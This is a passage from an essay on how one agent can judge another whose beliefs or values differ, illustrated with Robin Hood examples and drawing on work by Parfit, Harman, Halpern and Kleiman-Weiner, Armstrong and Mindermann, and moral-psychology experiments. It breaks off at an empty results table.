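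One way to avoid it is to say that both judgements are justified, without saying that both are true. Lyons accepts that this is coherent. Two people with different evidence can both be justified in making conflicting forecasts of rain, even though only one forecast will be correct. But an opponent of relativism can also accept that both judgements are justified and still hold that only one of the women is right.

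Another way to avoid the contradiction is to build the standard into the meaning of each judgment. Alice then means that the abortion violates her group's norms, and Barbara means that it doesn't violate hers. This removes the disagreement along with the contradiction, so the two are confused if they think they disagree. Lyons also rejects the reply that they disagree in attitude. He thinks that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs, and it isn't clear how two compatible beliefs could support conflicting attitudes.

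The Robin Hood program works much like the second proposal, because the verdicts "unethical by Robin Hood's knowledge" and "ethical by Little John's" are compatible. That is fine for a program, but two agents who exchange such verdicts haven't yet disagreed. They do disagree if they share a purse and have to decide whether to give Peter a second gift.

Gilbert Harman defended a relativism that combines the two kinds. According to the encyclopedia, he thought that telling people they ought to do something implies that they have motivating reasons to do it, and that they are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly entered into an agreement with others. He also assumed that the person making the judgement is a party to the same agreement. On this view, Robin Hood can't properly say that Prince John ought to stop taxing the poor if Prince John, even when reasoning well, would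 recognise no reason to stop. That is hard to accept, although Robin Hood can still call the tax terrible and fight it.

Lyons replied that Harman's evidence has simpler explanations. We may hold back from condemning people with very different commitments because we can't influence them, or because we think it unfair to judge people by standards that aren't theirs. The second explanation is a moral view about judging, and someone can hold it without believing that moral truth varies. According to the MIT notes, Harman also argued directly from the link between duties and reasons. His case therefore depends largely on the claim that a duty can't apply to someone who has no motive to follow it, which many philosophers reject.

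An agent can often borrow from another's perspective without accepting relativism. In Harman's (1978) example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both may be subject to the same principle, to drive on the side that law and custom require. Similarly, Robin Hood can borrow Little John's belief that Peter is poor and keep his own morality. He needs to explain what he can learn from the resulting verdict only if he borrows Little John's moral rules.

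### What the agent knew

Even if everyone agrees on the ethics, they can disagree about which facts a verdict should use. To address this, Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* distinguishes several senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine article *not knowing everything that matters* quotes and criticises these distinctions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence strongly supports and those beliefs were true. Parfit later added a moral-belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong exactly when the agent believes it is.

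In the magazine's example, someone takes candy from a baby for his own amusement and throws it in the dirt, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. He has saved the baby's life, so his act isn't wrong in the fact-relative sense, but it is wrong in the belief-relative sense and he still deserves criticism for it. If the candy had been labeled as poisonous to infants, and a kinder person had let the baby eat it because he drew no conclusion from the label, his act would have been wrong in the evidence-relative sense.

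These senses distinguish the people in Robin Hood's table. By Robin Hood's morality, robbing the weaver was wrong given the facts but not given Little John's beliefs. Whether it was wrong given the evidence depends on details, such as whether the coat obviously didn't fit. Prince John's tax was wrong given the facts, the evidence and his beliefs about who was poor. It was acceptable only by his own moral beliefs. Will Scarlet's taking of the shilling was wrong only by his own moral beliefs.

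The Philosophers' Magazine considers a tidier alternative, in which "wrong" has one sense and we say whether we are taking as given the facts, the evidence, or what the agent believed. It objects that a limited set of facts may not determine an answer. Suppose we ask what a woman ought to do given only that she made a promise. The answer depends on whether she made it freely or under duress, but if we include that fact, we are no longer going only by the promise.

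A program avoids the difficulty because its knowledge base is a finite list and its rules mention only certain facts. But someone had to choose which facts go on the list. If it contains nothing about where Little John got the money, the judge can't object that he stole it.

A medical case shows how much depends on whether we judge an agent by the facts or by her evidence. Donald Regan introduced cases with this structure in 1980, and Frank Jackson described another in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). The version here is Michael Zimmerman's, with his numbers, as presented in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011). Jill is a physician, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug B will certainly cure him partially. Her evidence gives drugs A and C a 50% chance each of curing him completely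 and a 50% chance of killing him. In fact A would cure him and C would kill him, but Jill cannot know this. If she gives him no drug, he will be permanently incurable.

A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. The expected value of drug A is therefore 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

| Jill's choice | Expected value on her evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
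| Drug A | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

On the objective view, Jill ought to do what is actually best, so she ought to give A. On the prospective view, which Zimmerman favours, she ought to do what has the highest expected value on her evidence, so she ought to give B. (The subjective view tells her to do whatever she believes is best. That is little help, because she doesn't know which option it is.)

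Zimmerman argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, although she knows for certain that one of A and C would be better. If the objective view were correct, she would knowingly be doing wrong, so he concludes that it is false.

Smith thinks the argument proves too much. She describes another physician, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can leave it untreated, which at worst scores −30, or try one of two treatments, which at worst score −110 and −160 because the patient might lose the use of a hand. He has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that leaving the tremor untreated doesn't have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still leave it untreated, to avoid the worst outcomes. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the prospective view would then be false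 too, and a rule of minimising the worst possible loss would replace it. A case with even less information could then defeat that rule in the same way.

She also doubts that Zimmerman can draw his line in the right place. He lets a conscientious person risk doing wrong, so Jill may give drug B even if she is 99.998% sure that it is wrong. It would be strange if becoming 100% sure meant she could not.

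Smith concludes only that this argument doesn't establish the prospective view, not that the view is false. Another option is to say that Jill objectively ought to give A and subjectively ought to give B. Zimmerman rejects this, complaining that it gives her two answers when she wanted one. That seems a fair complaint for Jill, who has to pick a drug. It is weaker for a judge, who may want to know separately whether the treatment was the best one and whether Jill acted well.

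A judge that mixes up the two questions can reach badly wrong verdicts. Suppose it learned afterwards which drug was safe and applied the harsh rule from the Robin Hood program, approving only the top action on its own list. It would condemn Jill for her cautious choice and approve of a reckless colleague who gave drug A and was lucky.

### Ignorance of fact, and how much blame it removes

Jill isn't to blame for what she doesn't know, but some people are to blame for their ignorance. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a doctor who honestly believes that a medication has no harmful side effects. A patient with a heart condition takes it and dies. The literature sent to the doctor warned specifically about such patients, but he was too lazy to read it. His ignorance is culpable, so it doesn't excuse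 him. The same is true of a driver who has had several beers and thinks he is unlikely to hit anyone.

Their definition measures how blameworthy an action is for a particular bad outcome. Call the action a, an alternative a′, and the outcome φ. The first ingredient is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

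This can't be the whole story. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't normally blame him. The second ingredient is therefore cost. If c(a) is the expected cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to the alternative is:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

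N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The judge computes the formula for every alternative and takes the highest result, which lies between 0 and 1.

To use some made-up numbers, suppose the lazy doctor's only alternative was a safe older drug that would have taken 10 units of extra effort, while the new drug took none, and that N is 100. By his own probabilities, neither drug could kill the patient, so δ = 0 − 0 = 0 and his blameworthiness is 0. A judge who relies on the literature would instead give such patients a 30% risk of death from the new drug. Then δ = 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, the cost factor is (100 − 10)/100 = 0.9, and his blameworthiness is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, even though what he did and wanted is the same in both calculations.

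It doesn't follow that the judge should always use its own probabilities. Suppose Jill gambles on drug A or C instead of giving B, and all the drugs take her the same effort to give. On her evidence, her blameworthiness for the risk of John's death is 0.5 whichever she picks. A judge who knows what the drugs do would put it at 0 for A and 1 for C, though she had the same reasons for choosing either.

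Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend judging the lazy doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the relevant literature. This is close to Parfit's evidence-relative sense, and it gives sensible answers for both doctors. More generally, they let the user of the formula choose the probabilities that seem most appropriate. Somebody still has to decide how much a doctor should read. A strict judge might expect him to have read every journal, and a lenient one only the warnings sent to his office. How much he should read is a question about his duties, so a moral disagreement can reappear as a disagreement over which probabilities to use.

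The cost term raises a similar problem. Choosing N means judging how much cost matters. If N were 20 instead of 100, the doctor's cost factor would be 0.5 and his blameworthiness 0.15. The utility function is also the agent's own. If Prince John would find it agonising to give up his tax income, and the judge counts that agony as a cost of stopping, then his greed lowers his blameworthiness. A judge can refuse to count it, since whoever builds the model partly chooses the cost variables, but that is also a moral decision.

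Low expectations of other people can also reduce an agent's blame. In another of the paper's examples, fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch. A fisherman who believes that hardly anyone else will hold back thinks his own restraint would make no difference, so his blameworthiness is low. If all the fishermen believe this, perhaps justifiably, each may bear less than an equal share of the blame, although together they could easily have saved the fish. Treated as a single agent, the group has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

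Blameworthiness in this sense ignores intention, which they define separately as another part of moral responsibility. For example, a man might deliberately poison someone when a third person would otherwise certainly have made him shoot the victim. The poisoning didn't make the death any more likely, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0, although most people would want to know that he meant to kill.

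### Ignorance of right and wrong

The formula also leaves out Prince John's best excuse. It starts from an outcome that the judge already considers bad, and accounts only for how likely the agent should have thought it. Prince John knew that his taxes would leave people hungry, but he didn't know that this was wrong, if Robin Hood is right that it was.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that moral ignorance can excuse just as factual ignorance can. Suppose Prince John grew up at a court where everyone assumed that peasants exist to be taxed. If he doesn't know that the tax is wrong, then on their view he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for not knowing. That requires him to have done something blameworthy earlier, such as refusing to listen to a critic. But perhaps he didn't know that was wrong either, in which case the same question arises again. So he is to blame only if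 at some point he did something he knew at the time was wrong. Outsiders can rarely be sure that someone did this, and people may do it so seldom that far fewer of them deserve blame than we think.

Elizabeth Harman (not Gilbert Harman) disagrees. She thinks people who believe they are acting permissibly can still be blameworthy, even if they weren't careless in forming their moral views. They are blameworthy because they don't care enough about the things that matter morally. Caring about these things is different from caring about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Prince John, for example, may be very anxious to do right and still not care whether peasants eat.

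This explains why the two kinds of ignorance might differ. When Little John robs the weaver by mistake, he shows no lack of concern for the poor. He would be horrified to learn the truth, whereas Prince John already knows the facts and isn't horrified.

A defender of Rosen and Zimmerman can reply that Prince John didn't choose what to care about. It seems unfair to blame him for failing to meet a demand nobody around him had ever heard of. But people who knowingly do wrong didn't choose their upbringing either, and we usually blame them, so this reply could excuse nearly everyone. Harman's side has more trouble with hard questions. Suppose two physicians think carefully about whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment and reach opposite conclusions. At least one of them may be mistaken, but it is difficult to believe the mistake must come from not caring enough about the patient.

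Harman's view seems more convincing for Prince John than for the physicians, who seem to have a stronger case for being excused. If so, a judge can't treat all moral ignorance the same way. It has to find out what the mistake reveals about the agent, which is harder than showing that the agent was mistaken.

Some definitions of responsibility assume, without argument, that ignorance can count as an excuse. The 2017 report by Boissier and colleagues defines responsibility as a judgement based partly on the agent's awareness of bad consequences and its appreciation that the action is wrong. By that definition, Prince John's ignorance counts in his favour. The report also notes that artificial agents currently can't meet the criteria for legal personality, so only doctrines such as liability for defective products or vicarious liability might apply to them. If a programmer wrote a program's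 cruel rules, we can trace the program's moral ignorance back to the programmer and ask what the programmer knew.

Robin Hood doesn't have to settle any of this before deciding whom to trust with the gold, because Prince John will spend it on himself even if he is blameless. The dispute matters much more if Robin Hood wants to punish Prince John.

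## Can a judge infer another agent's beliefs and values from its behaviour?

Robin Hood can't tell from a verdict of "unethical" why Little John gave money to Peter, so he can't tell from it whether to correct Little John, punish him or leave him alone.

The ETHICAA team point out in ANR's 2018 report that agents can't always ask each other, so a judge must be able to work out another's ethics by watching. They suggest counting how often an agent's acts satisfy a rule, and assuming that it follows the rule if the proportion is high. But they admit that this count can't distinguish a general rule from a narrower one. Friar Tuck thinks all stealing is wrong, and Little John objects only to stealing from the poor. If Little John watches Tuck for a year, Tuck will score 100% on Little John's rule, and Little John may conclude that they agree. To learn otherwise, he would have to notice the rich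 men Tuck could have robbed and didn't. (Even then, Tuck may just have been afraid of their guards.)

A better method is to list the possible explanations and ask how well each one predicts what the agent did.

### Working backwards from a gift

Suppose that Peter is rich, Robin Hood knows it, and Little John gives Peter money. Robin Hood considers two explanations. Explanation A is that Little John shares Robin Hood's values but thinks Peter is poor. Explanation B is that Little John knows Peter is rich and likes to favour his friends. Robin Hood and Little John have been friends for years, so before the gift Robin Hood gives A a prior probability of 0.75 and B a prior probability of 0.25. He also estimates that the probability of the gift would be 0.8 under A and 0.6 under B. These two estimates are called likelihoods.

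Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(A if gift) = (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8

So the gift makes Robin Hood slightly more confident that Little John shares his values, even though Robin's blind verdict on the gift is "unethical". The change is small because the gift was fairly likely under both explanations.

Robin Hood then tells Little John that Peter is rich, and Little John gives Peter money again. Someone who only wanted to help the poor would hardly ever do this, so the likelihood under A is now 0.05. Under B it is still 0.6, because Little John already knew that Peter was rich.

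| | A: shares Robin Hood's values, thinks Peter is poor | B: knows the truth, favours friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of the first gift | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the first gift | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the second gift | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the second gift | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If Little John had kept his money the second time, the probability would have risen to about 0.90 that he shares Robin Hood's values and had thought Peter was poor until he heard otherwise.

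The conversation distinguishes between the explanations because it should change Little John's belief without changing his values, but this only works if he believes what he hears. If there is an even chance that an honest but misinformed Little John would think Robin Hood was mistaken, the likelihood of the second gift under A is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.425, and the probability of A falls only to 0.74.

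Bayes' rule also divides probability only among the explanations Robin Hood has considered. If Little John thinks every gift is good, whoever receives it, he will give both times, and Robin Hood will become 75% sure that Little John favours his friends. Watching how Little John treats a rich stranger would expose the mistake, but Robin Hood has no reason to check unless he has thought of this third explanation.

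### Beliefs and stakes that cancel out

Some combinations of beliefs and values predict the same choices however well Robin Hood designs his tests. Suppose Little John is deciding whether to leave a loaf for Peter, who may be starving. He counts leaving it as a gain of 8 if Peter is starving and a loss of 1 if he isn't, because the loaf will go mouldy. He thinks the probability that Peter is starving is 0.2. Will Scarlet thinks it is 0.5, but he counts the gain as only 3.2 and the loss as 1.6. Multiplied by their probabilities, the gain is 1.6 and the loss is 0.8 for both men, so both would leave the loaf.

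| | Probability × gain if Peter is starving | Probability × loss if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Little John | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Will Scarlet | 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |

An agent that maximises expected value acts on these products, so both men leave the loaf. They will also make the same choice about two loaves or half a loaf, as long as the ratios between their values stay the same. Yet they have different beliefs and care different amounts about Peter's hunger. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because an outcome's value to the agent can depend on the state of the world.

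New evidence doesn't help here. If both men hear a rumour that is three times as likely if Peter is starving as if he isn't, the ratio of the first product to the second rises from 2 to 6 for each of them, so they still agree. If they learn for certain that he is starving, both leave the loaf, and if they learn that he isn't, neither does. The conversation about Peter's wealth was informative only because explanations A and B predicted different actions from Little John once he knew the truth.

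Robin Hood could offer each man a ticket that pays 100 pence if Peter is starving. Little John should pay up to 20 pence for it and Will up to 50, which would reveal how probable each thinks it is that Peter is starving. But this assumes that a penny is worth the same to each man whether or not Peter is starving. Someone who planned to spend his winnings on bread for Peter would value the money more if Peter were starving. Robin Hood therefore has to assume something about the men's values before he can infer their beliefs from their bets.

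### Why any values fit any behaviour

Little John and Will act in line with their values, given their beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming that an agent does this.

They describe an agent with two components. Its reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, according to how much the agent wants it. Its planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every state, so p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so it can predict the agent perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching it.

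Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Other planners do use the reward function but still fit the behaviour. Applied to Little John, the possibilities include these:

| What Little John wants | How he chooses | What he does |
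|---|---|---|
| To help the poor | He does what serves his aims best | Gives to people he thinks are poor |
| To harm the poor | He does what serves his aims worst | The same |
| Nothing at all | He follows fixed habits | The same |
| To do exactly what he does | He takes the action he wants most at each moment | The same |

If you reverse both an agent's wants and the way it pursues them, its behaviour stays the same. For example, a villain who always fails can behave just like a good person who succeeds.

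Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the villain, however absurd he seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Describing the villain takes only a couple more minus signs than describing the generous man, so the two are about equally simple. A judge therefore can't use simplicity to tell an agent's values from their exact opposite.

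The explanations that a man wants nothing and that he wants to do exactly what he does are both among the simplest that fit his behaviour. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate his policy, and these two add almost nothing to that information.

The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negation are short to write.

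They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the silly ones. One of their reasons is that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant digits can influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so an account of Little John's mistakes would also contain information about whoever wrote it. These arguments are plausible but fairly loose. The result about the villain doesn't depend on them, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't identify someone's values.

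Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, but this ambiguity is harmless. Two reward functions may also recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, so an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because there the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

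The theorem concerns rewards, but a similar problem arises for beliefs and values. A wish to help the poor leads someone to give to Peter only if he believes Peter is poor, so beliefs are part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Each time Little John gives to a rich man, a friend can suppose that he mistook the man for poor, and each time he gives to a poor man, an enemy can suppose that he had a selfish motive. If neither of them limits what he is willing to suppose, nothing Little John does can settle their disagreement.

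In practice people often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what agents probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Robin Hood made such an assumption when he put the likelihood of a second gift at 0.05. He assumed that a man who wants to help the poor and knows that Peter is rich will usually not give Peter money.

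### Allowing for mistakes and temptation

A judge who assumes that people are perfectly rational, and so always do what they value most, can reach a definite answer, but it will often be wrong. Will Scarlet thinks he should give away whatever he doesn't need. If he still keeps a shilling for wine every week, the judge will conclude that he values wine above the poor. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes the same point about a daily smoker who wishes he could quit.

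Their program infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It assumes that agents choose what seems best to them, with some random error, but that they may have false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate rewards. A reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Such an agent can prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow while preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, so it will abandon its plan to wait for the $110 when the 30th day arrives. Only some agents foresee this. The program starts with many combinations of these traits and uses Bayes' rule to find which ones best explain the agent's actions.

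Evans and colleagues compared the program with people, who looked at maps of a person walking to lunch. One walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but turns into a donut shop on the way. Another walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second experiment, people didn't know what the walker knew. They explained the routes in their own words (31 people for the first route and 40 for the second) and appealed more to preferences and false beliefs. For example, the second walker might have gone to a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program's three leading types of explanation for each route matched the participants'.

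In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the donut shop twice and the café once. Still, 54% inferred that he preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 0.59. A version of the program that did not account for impatience inferred that he preferred the donut shop.

That 54% is weak evidence of a majority. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, but for 50 people, 7 points is roughly one standard error, and the 95% margin would be about 14 points. The result still suggests that many people don't just count visits.

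There is also no fact about what the walkers wanted, because they were invented. The study shows that the program explains behaviour in roughly the way people do, but if people are bad at this, the program would be too. Evans and colleagues name finding another standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

### Personal wishes and shared rules

A judge can also mistake obedience to a rule for a personal wish. If Little John sees one of the Merry Men give away his own dinner, the man may be generous, or he may be following a rule the band has about sharing food.

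*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people distinguish norms from desires by assuming that everyone in a setting is subject to the same norms, while desires vary from person to person. Tan and Ong tested this with 200 participants in the United States, using two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The other story has the same structure but is about littering.

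Tan and Ong asked one group of participants to estimate the probabilities used in the inference, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. Another group estimated directly how likely it was that the norm existed after various events. Tan and Ong then applied Bayes' rule to the first group's estimates and compared the results with the second group's answers.

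Participants thought the norm less likely to exist when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again when Casey objected. The model's estimates changed in the same way. Casey's behaviour was evidence about a rule for Bailey only because the model applied the same rule to both of them. In the paper's preferred version of the model, norms influence people's desires as well as their actions. This version's answers had an average correlation of 0.939 with those of the participants.

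The tray story gives little support for including norms in the model, because a version with only desires did as well as the favoured version (both had a correlation of 0.944). The littering story gives stronger support, with a correlation of 0.934 for the favoured version and 0.772 for the version with only desires. Participants' estimates also varied a lot, and the correlations compare averages, so the model may not describe how any one person reasons.

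Assuming that everyone shares the same norms is useful in a cafeteria but risky in a group whose members follow different ones. Suppose Friar Tuck has a personal rule against robbery, and Little John accepts no such rule. If the Sheriff hears Tuck tell Little John off for robbing a rich merchant, and assumes that the Merry Men all follow one set of rules, he will wrongly conclude that the band forbids robbery.

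### When both agents can see the facts

Inferring values is easier if the judge knows what the other agent believes. In a binary dictator game, one player sees two ways of dividing money with a passive partner and chooses one. The chooser can't be mistaken about who gets what, so false beliefs can't explain the choice.

Several motives may still fit the same choice. Suppose Little John can take 3 coins and give Peter 3, or take 5 and give Peter 1, and he chooses the even split. He might care about Peter's coins even more than his own, or he might care only about his own but feel guilty about being ahead. Suppose each of his own coins is worth 1 to him. If each of Peter's coins is worth 1.2 to him, the even split is worth 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 and the uneven one 5 + 1.2 = 6.2. If Peter's coins are worth nothing to him but each coin by which he is ahead subtracts 0.6, the even split is again worth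 more, at 3 compared with 5 − 2.4 = 2.6.

Now Little John chooses between 3 coins each and an option that gives him 2 and Peter 5. If he cares about Peter's coins, he takes the second option, which is worth 8 to him. If he only feels guilty about being ahead, he chooses the even split.

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) drew payoffs at random from 1 to 5 so that choices of this sort would come up. Their model of the observer starts with a probability distribution over the weights a chooser might give to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead. It updates this distribution using Bayes' rule after each choice.

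They first tested the model on 945 simulated pairs. After 24 rounds, the correlation between the chooser's true altruism and the observer's estimate was 0.886. Towards the end of the game, it was about 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic ones. Observers that started with very confident estimates revised them more slowly. The test favoured the model because the observers already knew the form of the chooser's utility function and had to learn only the weights.

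In one experiment, 83 people watched four programmed characters and predicted what they would do next. The characters were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic (preferring to lose money). A single choice often revealed little about which character had made it. For example, the first three would all take 4 more for themselves at a cost of 2 to the other player. A Bayesian learner with continuous weights matched people's predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives did, and better than more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into fixed types.

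Stanley and colleagues found that when people played with each other, most choosers valued a stranger's payoff but gave their own about nine times as much weight. Choosers also minded being ahead more than being behind. Observers predicting these choices expected self-interest to dominate, but they started with the mistaken belief that choosers would mind being behind more than being ahead. A judge who sees only one or two choices has little chance to correct such a mistake, so its conclusions will largely reflect its initial assumptions.

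### Goals are easier to recover than moral outlooks

Dictator games test only a narrow set of values. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tried to infer broader moral outlooks from the behaviour of agents whose values they had assigned. Each agent was Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, playing a character in a text-based dungeon. The researchers gave it one of four goals (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The paper calls these alignments "belief systems", but they are closer to goodness knowledge than to beliefs about facts.

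The researchers trained neural networks to identify the goal and the alignment from game records, using 10,338 games after filtering. The networks identified the goal 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network identified the alignment only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

Harmful behaviour was somewhat easier to interpret. The networks recognised evil characters 43.0% of the time on average and good characters 30.5%. Starace and Soule argue that betrayal has few innocent explanations, whereas someone may help a stranger out of kindness, to follow a rule or to gain an ally. However, the networks recognised neutral evil characters only 28.0% of the time.

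The gap between goals and alignments may partly reflect how the agents played their characters. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reported the abuse to the authorities, saying that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent. The scoring system gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training made it reluctant to be cruel. If a character's assigned values don't affect what it does, no judge can infer them from its behaviour. The scoring system also sometimes gave similar alignments identical ratings, which made some confusion between them inevitable.

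It is therefore hard to say how much of the 34.0% reflects a general limit on inference. The best network had only 21.4 million parameters, and a stronger judge might do better. But the difference between goals and alignments is large, and it makes sense, because someone who wants wealth has to pick up treasure, while someone who is good can be good in many ways, some of which look just like obedience or self-interest.

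Starace and Soule also applied the same trained networks to games played by three other language models. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for goals and between 11% and 22% for alignments. Networks trained on those models might have done better, but the researchers didn't test this. A judge trained on one kind of agent can therefore be badly wrong about another, which is a serious problem in an open system where many of the agents are unfamiliar.

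### Better tests

More observations of the same kind may add little. Starace and Soule increased the share of locations that tested the characters' values from 30% to 81% and also recorded questions the characters asked, but for one type of network, accuracy on alignments rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

A judge learns more from situations in which the remaining explanations of an agent's behaviour predict different acts. Robin Hood could test each kind of knowledge separately. To check for a factual disagreement, he could tell Little John the truth about Peter and see whether the gifts stop. To check for a difference in values, he could see whether Little John also gives to a rich stranger. A difference in principles should show up when duty and desire conflict, such as when Little John badly wants to keep the money but meets a man they both know is poor. If Little John gives anyway, he probably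 doesn't share the principle that an act must be desired to be right.

Each test depends on the other two kinds of knowledge staying fixed. If Little John refuses the poor man, he may be following a different principle or may have come to care less about poverty.

Emotions can provide additional evidence. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) outlines a formal method for inferring an agent's values from its emotions. In one example, a robot sees its user become upset after dropping a cup of coffee. The user might care about the cup or the coffee. Later the user drops an empty cup and isn't upset, so the robot concludes that the user cared about the coffee. Similarly, Robin Hood could watch Little John's face when he learns that Peter is rich. If Little John looks horrified, he probably meant to help a poor man, and if he shrugs, he probably knew already or didn't care.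 Luo and colleagues haven't tested their method, and it assumes that the emotion is sincere.

Robin Hood could also ask, but an agent with something to hide may lie, or act differently when it knows someone is watching. Suppose Little John favours his friends but realises that the conversation about Peter is a test, so the probability of a second gift under B falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If he then gives Peter nothing, Robin Hood's confidence in A rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, because Little John would now probably keep his money under either explanation.

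## How well do people judge those whose beliefs or values differ?

People are the best-studied judges of agents unlike themselves, and they can go wrong in two ways. Robin Hood might misread Little John, for example by wrongly assuming he knew that Peter was rich. Or he might understand that Little John thought Peter was poor, and condemn him anyway. Better information about Little John would correct only the first error.

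### Poison in the coffee

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, gave people short stories that varied what an agent believed and what happened. In a typical story, Grace spoons white powder into a co-worker's coffee. In two of the four versions she thinks it is sugar, and in the other two she thinks it is poison. With each belief, the co-worker dies in one version and is fine in the other.

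The most informative comparison is between an attempted killing and an accidental one. In the attempt, Grace gives her co-worker a harmless powder that she thinks is poison. In the accident, she gives her co-worker poison that she thinks is sugar because of the container's label. Young and Waytz (2013) report that almost everyone judges the attempt to be morally worse, although only the accident kills anyone. People make this partially informed judgement using their own morals and Grace's beliefs.

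People still usually think worse of the Grace who kills by accident than of a Grace who serves real sugar. Young (2011) points out that the unlucky one both causes a death and holds a false belief, while the other does neither. People who think the unlucky Grace should have checked the powder may be blaming her for carelessness rather than ignoring her innocent belief.

These stories test only whether people consider an agent's beliefs when judging her, because the narrator states what Grace believed. A jury would have to decide whether to believe her. The 64 stories used in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* are simplified in other ways too. The harm is always a physical injury, the agent never gains from it, and nothing indicates how the agent and victim are related. The same study reports recency effects, in which later information has more influence. Some of the weight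 people seem to give outcomes may therefore come from reading about them last.

### Wrong, or to blame?

Suppose two men drive home drunk from the same bar, and one hits a tree while the other hits a child. Cushman (2008) notes in *Crime and punishment* that in Massachusetts the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison, although their behavior seems equally wrong.

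To test whether ordinary judgements follow the same pattern, Cushman recruited 1,120 online volunteers for three experiments. Each person rated eight stories on a seven-point scale. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. Versions of the story differed in whether she thought the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Different groups rated how wrong her behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame she deserved, and how much punishment she deserved.

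The first two experiments gave these results for how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained:

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
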